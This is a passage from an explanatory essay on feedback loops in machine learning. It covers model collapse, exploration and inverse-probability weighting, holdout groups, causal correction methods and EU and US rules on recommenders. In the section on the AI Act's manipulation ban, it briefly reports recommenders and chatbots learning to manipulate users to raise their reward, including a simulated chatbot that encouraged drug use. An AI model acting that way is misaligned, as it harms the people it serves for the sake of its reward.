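Rare subjects are the most likely to disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose one of 100 medical texts is about a rare disease. A model learns this share perfectly and writes 100 new texts, each with a 1% chance of being about the disease. The next model trains only on these. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of them is about the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one writes about it. The chance that the disease has disappeared is 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten. The disease could also become more common for a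 while by chance, but only its disappearance is likely to be permanent. The most common subjects survive, so the later texts can look normal.

This outcome depends on throwing the human-written texts away. If developers keep them and add the new ones, the original text about the disease stays in the collection, although it may become a smaller share of it. Fresh human-written text can also restore what a model has lost. Suppose half of each new collection comes from people, who still write about the disease 1% of the time:

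next share = ½ × 1% + ½ × current share

If the disease has disappeared, its share rises on average to 0.5%, then 0.75%, then 0.875%, approaching 1%. Hardt cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and Bertrand and colleagues, who found that accumulated or fresh real data can stabilise training in this way. This fits Hardt's own result that retraining can recover a signal that does not depend on the model.

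Generated material is already widespread, and Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online. The research on collapse examines what repeated training on such material can do, but it does not show that any chatbot in public use has deteriorated because of it. The remedy assumes that people's writing remains independent of the models. If doctors draft their reports with a chatbot that never mentions the rare disease, some of the text that developers count as human will leave it out too.

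## What can developers do, and what does the law require?

Developers can correct a language model with text that people wrote without a chatbot, because the model did not influence that text. Developers of other systems similarly need either data that the model did not influence or a record of how it did. Collecting either one reduces clicks and takes money, and in medicine it can lead to deaths. Even with perfect data, developers have to choose the system's goal, and the law has begun to limit that choice.

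### Recording what the system did

A video site's records show what people watched. To study its own influence, the site must also record what it displayed and where, what it predicted, and how likely it was to display each item.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show why the predictions matter. In their simplest case, a prediction pushes the outcome in proportion to its size:

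outcome = effect of the person's features + α × prediction + chance

Engineers who train a model on records from an old system, without its predictions, absorb the old system's influence into the model. When a new system makes different predictions, the model's average squared error rises by

α² × average of (new prediction − old prediction)²

If each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing, α is 0.5. Raising a video's forecast from 10 minutes to 16 then adds 0.25 × 36 = 9 to the squared error, equivalent to a miss of 3 minutes. This extra error disappears only if predictions have no influence or the new system makes the same predictions as the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that standard research datasets rarely include the predictions people received.

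### Random exploration

A recommender that always displays its top choices collects no data on how users respond to the rest. Exploration means choosing some items at random, so that every item has a chance of appearing. If a site fills 2% of its slots at random, and random items get half as many clicks as its usual choices, the site loses 1% of its clicks.

Exploration lets engineers correct for how often the site showed each item. Take a site with 1,000 users that shows a new song to a random 10% of them, and 5 of those 100 people click on it. It shows an established song to a random 80%, and 24 of those 800 people click. The raw clicks favour the established song by 24 to 5. Inverse-probability weighting divides each song's clicks by the chance that a user would see it:

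new song: 5 / 0.10 = 50 clicks

established song: 24 / 0.80 = 30 clicks

These figures estimate how many clicks each song would get if the site showed it to everyone, and they put the new song first.

Weighting the clicks increases the variance of the estimates. Each click on the new song counts as ten, so three clicks instead of five would have given an estimate of 30, and seven would have given 70. A difference of two clicks on the established song would change its estimate by only 2.5. If the true totals are 50 and 30, the typical error is about 21 clicks for the new song and under 3 for the established one. To halve the error for the new song, the site would have to show it to about 31% of users. Engineers often cap the weights instead, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

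The chance of seeing an item usually differs between users, so engineers need to know it for each user. If the site shows a jazz song to half of jazz fans and to 5% of everyone else, a fan's click gets a weight of 2 and anyone else's gets a weight of 20. Weighting fails when the chance is zero, as it is for applicants whom a bank always rejects. It also cannot reverse a change in taste, so someone who has come to love a song by hearing it every day will still click on it wherever it appears.

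### Groups that the model does not reach

A holdout group is a set of people the model does not influence. Exploration varies single recommendations, while a holdout can show how the whole system affects people over months or years. A shopping site might give a random 1% of customers a plain list of products for a year, then compare their purchases with everyone else's.

In medicine, a holdout can harm the people in it. If a hospital left 100 of the high-risk patients from the earlier example untreated so that later models could learn their risk without treatment, it would expect 20 avoidable deaths. That is very hard to justify once doctors know the treatment works.

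Hospitals can instead withhold the model's warning and let doctors treat patients as they did before. This is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps. In the radiotherapy example, a model that looked more accurate led to 20 extra deaths, so patients whose doctors did not have it would have been better off. Hospitals can also start using a model at different, randomly chosen times, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group and all of them eventually get the model.

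These designs measure the model's effect but not the risk without treatment, because doctors still treat many of the patients. They are also temporary. Once a trial shows that the model saves lives, withholding it leads to preventable deaths, but without a holdout the hospital's data soon reflect the model's influence again.

### Adjusting for a recommender's earlier predictions

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies weighting to a recommender that retrains after every round. Earlier ratings affect the next recommendation only through the preferences that the system infers from them, so engineers can remove the loop's effect on the data by adjusting for those preferences. They weight each rating by the inverse of the chance that the system would make that recommendation, given the preferences it had inferred at the time.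 The site does not have to estimate this chance, because its own program calculated it.

Many sites never recommend the same item to someone twice. After the first time, the chance is zero and the weight would be infinite. Krauth and colleagues fill these gaps with ratings from other rounds, under three assumptions:

- A recommendation does not affect other users' ratings, or the same user's ratings of other items, in that round.
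- A user would give an item the same rating, on average, in any round.
- Every user has some chance of getting every item in at least one round.

In the simplest version, the site makes one recommendation per round and never repeats a pairing of user and item. If there are N possible pairings, a rating from round s has the following weight after t rounds:

weight = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P]

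Here P is the chance that the system would choose that pairing in round s. With 100 pairings, 90 remain in round 11, so each would have a 1 in 90 chance if the system chose at random. All ratings would then have the same weight, which we can call 1.

| Chance of the pairing in round 11 | Weight after 50 rounds | Weight after 90 rounds | Weight after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the random chance | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1 |
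| The random chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-fifth of the random chance | 3.25 | 1.45 | 1 |

One correction gives less weight to ratings of items that the system favoured and more to ratings of items it neglected. The correction fades as users rate more items, because once every user has rated everything, the system's choices no longer determine which ratings are missing.

Krauth and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, it reduced the average squared error by 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reduced it to 1.896, and giving popular items less weight reduced it only to 1.990. In two other simulations, the method also improved predictions, but a model that learned from random recommendations usually did better.

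The method made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on MovieLens ratings. But it increased the similarity in a version of the simulation that Chaney and colleagues had used to show that feedback makes users more alike. Learning from random recommendations also increased the similarity there, which suggests that feedback was making those users' recommendations less alike. Removing the loop's effect on the data makes predictions more accurate, but the effect on variety depends on what the more accurate model recommends.

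The second assumption is the most doubtful on a real platform, since it assumes that recommendations don't change what people like. Krauth and colleagues say engineers could let preferences vary over time, but they would then need a model of how preferences change.

### Recovering ratings from a single snapshot

Researchers outside a platform rarely have records of its recommendations. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover people's intrinsic ratings from nothing but one table of users and items. They treat each observed table as the sum of the true ratings and the ratings that the recommender induced. Many pairs of tables add up to the same total, so they need strong assumptions to choose between them:

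1. The recommender works by finding items with similar ratings, and it feeds its results back into the table.
2. Nobody knows which recommendations each person followed, so an average probability stands in for them.
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same in the true and observed tables.
4. The effect of each further round of feedback shrinks by a constant factor, α.
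5. The recommender's total effect is limited, so that the sum over all rounds does not grow for ever.

They first adjust the table for how generously each person rates and how strongly each item's ratings vary. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits it into patterns, such as "people who like one space film like the others", and gives each a strength. Under the assumptions, feedback turns a true strength σ into σ/(1 − ασ²). Sinha and colleagues solve this for the true strength:

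true strength = −1/(2α × observed) + √(1/(4α² × observed²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 becomes 0.78, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.41. The correction shrinks the strong pattern more than the weak one (61% versus 17%) because a recommender that looks for similarities amplifies the strongest ones most.

Sinha and colleagues then count the share of ratings that seem to show the recommender's influence:

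| Collection of ratings | What researchers know about feedback | Share of ratings that seem affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two collections) | No recommender | 0.04–0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | Little feedback | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | People could see what was popular | 0.15 |
| Wine ratings | Unknown | 0.16 |
| Netflix | Recommender in use | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (three collections) | Recommender in use | 0.28–0.38 |

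The scores put the collections with known feedback in the right order, which is encouraging. For 31 of the 40 television programmes tested, the first season also scored higher than the second, as one would expect if people find a programme through a recommendation and then continue with it by choice.

The shares are not literal measurements, though. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. This assumes that the recommender's effects are strong, and it makes the observed and corrected ratings differ most clearly. They also had no true ratings from Netflix or MovieLens to check against. They were surprised that ratings of beer and wine scored higher than ratings of fine foods, and suggested that features such as a wine's age might make people's ratings agree. If so, the method can count shared taste as a recommender's influence. It is useful for flagging data that deserve a closer look,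 but a platform with proper records does not need such strong assumptions.

### Using past predictions as inputs

A company that has recorded its predictions could train a new model on both people's features and the predictions they received, to forecast what would happen if the predictions were different. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues examine when this works.

It fails when the old system always gave the same prediction to people with the same features. Let the true relationship be outcome = x + 0.5 × prediction, where x is a single feature, and let the old system always predict x. The old records then fit three rules equally well:

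- outcome = 1.5x
- outcome = 1.5 × prediction
- outcome = x + 0.5 × prediction

Now a new system predicts 4 for someone whose x is 10 and whose true outcome is 12. The first rule, which ignores predictions, gives 15, an error of 3. The second, which uses the prediction as an input, gives 6, an error of 6. Adding the prediction as an input can thus double the error, and ordinary training produced a rule like the second in experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

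They prove that developers can identify the effect of a prediction from the data under any of three conditions. One is randomness in the old predictions, as long as it covers every prediction the new system might make. Some companies already add random noise to outputs to protect privacy, which would provide this randomness.

Another is that the old model was more complicated than the real relationship. If the model predicted from x and x², but x itself affects the outcome linearly, any trace of x² in the outcomes must have come through the predictions. This also requires the prediction's effect to be linear and the same for everyone.

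The last condition is that the system sorted people into categories. For example, a bank might label everyone who scores 600 or more "low risk". Applicants who score 599 and 601 are almost the same apart from the label, so a jump in repayment at 600 shows the label's effect. Engineers have to assume that the label would have had the same effect on people far from the cut-off.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 200,000 US Census records, altering the outcomes so that the predictions affected them. Under each condition, a model that took past predictions as inputs was about as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new system. Even a small amount of random noise was enough to get this result.

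All of these results assume that a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns. That assumption fails if applicants alter their data to get a better score, or if people influence one another. To use randomness, a lender would have to set interest rates partly by chance and see who defaults, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say lenders' regulatory requirements currently rule out. Companies may also fear that random outputs will make their service worse. The other two conditions don't require deliberate randomness, but engineers cannot confirm from the same records that the outcome is as simple as the method assumes.

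### Ranking by something other than engagement

A site that measured its influence perfectly could still use that knowledge to get more clicks. Some remedies described earlier change the training, for example by penalising large forecasts or predicted shifts in taste, or by moving models between groups of users. A more direct remedy is to change what the system predicts.

One alternative is to ask people. In April 2021, Facebook said it would make more use of direct feedback to learn which posts people find most valuable, as Benton (2021) reported in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*. Few people answer surveys, so a platform generally trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. This creates another missing-data problem, because the platform knows the chance that it asked someone and can weight the answers accordingly, but it doesn't know the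 chance that the person would reply. If only contented users answer, the model will learn only their tastes.

Survey answers can also conflict with engagement. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to rank the "bad" ones lower in the feed. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version. Results were more mixed in the experiments around the 2024 election, where the alternative rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it somewhat on X.

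Relying on people's stated preferences also has drawbacks. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds and found that they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted would have reduced angry and hostile content, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, and a survey of their preferences can't settle whether they should see opposing views.

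Platforms also collect signals other than engagement with posts and deliberate requests. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and adverts they see. These conversations can reveal interests that clicks would not. But someone who asks a chatbot about debt has not asked for a feed full of posts about debt. The chatbot's answers may also have influenced what the person went on to ask, and any resulting distortion carries over into the feed.

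### Letting users instruct the algorithm

In October 2026, Meta gave Facebook users a way to state their preferences in ordinary language. People can add or remove topics, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). After marking a post "Interested" or "Not interested", they may also get a follow-up question asking what they liked or disliked. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta said that recommendations would change "within the same session" (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

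Instagram has had similar controls for Reels since December 2025 and for its main feed since June 2026. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users cannot use these controls to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Meta offers a separate feed for those posts, with the newest first, according to its page *User Control*.

These controls could make a recommender's data reflect people's preferences more accurately. People who can ask for less of something do not need to ignore things they like, as some participants in the music-player study said they did.

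The difficulty comes when people's later clicks contradict their instructions. Someone who asks for fewer gambling videos may still click on one late at night. According to *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), from the marketing software company Postoria, Meta uses typed preferences alongside existing signals, such as viewing and engagement, and has published no formula for weighing them.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. In a hypothetical system, a person's interest score for gambling videos is 0.6 because they click on 60% of those they see. The person asks for fewer, and the system lowers the score to 0.1. Each day it then moves the score a tenth of the way towards the actual click rate:

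next score = 0.9 × current score + 0.1 × 0.6

If the person's habits stay the same, the score climbs back to 0.36 after one week and 0.49 after two. The instruction has lost half its effect after the first week, even though the person never withdrew it.

A stronger instruction that stopped the system from showing gambling videos altogether would keep the score low, because the system would record no clicks on them. The same kind of gap in the data misleads a bank about rejected applicants, but here it would preserve the user's decision. It would also hide a real change of mind, which is a bigger problem for a topic such as politics than for gambling.

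Some systems deal with this by letting instructions expire. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can post a public request that begins "Dear Algo", and the feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta (2026). That suits someone who wants more posts about a football tournament, but not someone trying to give up gambling, who would have to repeat the request in public every three days.

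When clicks and instructions disagree, the site could also ask the user a question such as "You asked for fewer of these. Has that changed?" and keep following the instruction until it gets an answer. Meta's follow-up questions could serve this purpose. A platform could test its formula by randomly assigning users to instructions that either last or fade, then asking both groups a month later whether they got the feed they wanted. Watch time would not show which version is better, because it would favour fading instructions whenever people ask for less of something they find hard to resist.

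### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Most of these measures are voluntary, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act makes one of them mandatory for some systems. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

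The list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness or help to triage emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. It also includes some police tools that assess individuals, but it does not clearly cover programs that only forecast where burglaries will happen. Social media recommenders are not on the list, although the European Parliament voted in 2023 to include those of the largest platforms.

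The wording also leaves gaps. The rule plainly covers a lender whose model updates itself every night on the latest repayments, but it is less clear whether it covers one that freezes its model and replaces it once a year with a version trained on the results. The rule would not cover a frozen hospital model, because the model doesn't learn in use, even though it can fulfil its own predictions by leading doctors to withhold treatment. The Act's general duties to manage risks and monitor systems in use would still apply. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would help with the measurements described above, but it does not require random exploration or a holdout group, and without either the logs may not reveal a model's influence.

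The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay depended on both institutions formally adopting the agreement. Under the new dates, the rule on feedback loops does not yet bind developers in December 2026. Once it does, companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

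### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, and has been in force since 2 February 2025. It bans a system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
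- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

These conditions resemble the four criteria of manipulation that Carroll, Chan and colleagues analysed, but the Act treats intent differently. An effect on behaviour is enough, even if nobody aimed for it, and under the Act's preamble a company need not have intended the harm. This matters for recommenders and chatbots that learn to influence people because doing so raises their reward. A company that makes such a system could still rely on the word "purposefully" as a defence, since its engineers never chose a manipulative technique. The Commission weakened that defence in its February 2025 guidelines by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it.

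The third condition is hard to prove. A regulator must establish what people would have done without the system, and the company may hold the only data that could show this. Many effects in this field are also small. An algorithm that moves the average user's opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation may matter to a country, but it is hard to identify a person it significantly harmed. The ban fits cases like the simulated chatbot that encouraged drug use in susceptible users much better than it fits a feed that gradually narrows what people watch. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

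### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates recommenders mainly through a different law, the Digital Services Act. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Three of its rules are relevant here.

Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. A platform could satisfy the duty to explain by stating that it ranks posts by predicted engagement, without disclosing how the ranking had changed its users' engagement.

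Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create each year, for example to elections, children or mental health, and to take steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider the design of the platforms' recommenders. This duty is broad enough to cover feedback loops, although the law does not name them.

Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed qualifies, and so does a list of the most popular items, although such a list can have its own feedback loop.

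The option is also less useful if it does not last. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling, because the apps kept returning people to the personalised one. Even a lasting choice may not undo the algorithm's earlier influence, since people may still follow accounts they found through it, as the experiment on X suggested.

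Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission issued the first in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission widened an investigation of X to cover X's new recommender. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and breached the Act.

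### A state law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but several states restrict feeds for children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this, with some exceptions, as a feed that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or their device. A feed of accounts the user chose to follow is still allowed.

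| | Digital Services Act, Article 38 | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Users of all ages, on the largest platforms | Minors |
| What they get by default | The platform may personalise the feed | A feed that is not personalised |
| Who can change this | The user | A parent |

California's rule is narrower but stronger, because most people keep the default setting. It also protects people before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow, which an opt-out for long-standing users cannot do. Its weakness is that platforms must know which users are minors. At first the law applied only when a platform actually knew a user's age, but from 1 January 2027 platforms must take reasonable steps to find out. A technology trade group challenged the law on free speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand but left room for individual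 companies to bring their own challenges.

Lawsuits have also changed feeds directly. In December 2026, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, as Bell (2026) reported in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*. Meta made the change under a multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general, and it is the first part of the settlement to take effect, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. The opt-out resembles the European rule more than the Californian one because teenagers have to choose it themselves, but it is not available to American adults.

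None of these laws requires a platform to measure how its recommender has changed its users. The Digital Services Act comes closest by giving approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms to study serious risks. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Researchers could request past predictions and each user's chance of seeing each post, but only if the platform recorded them.
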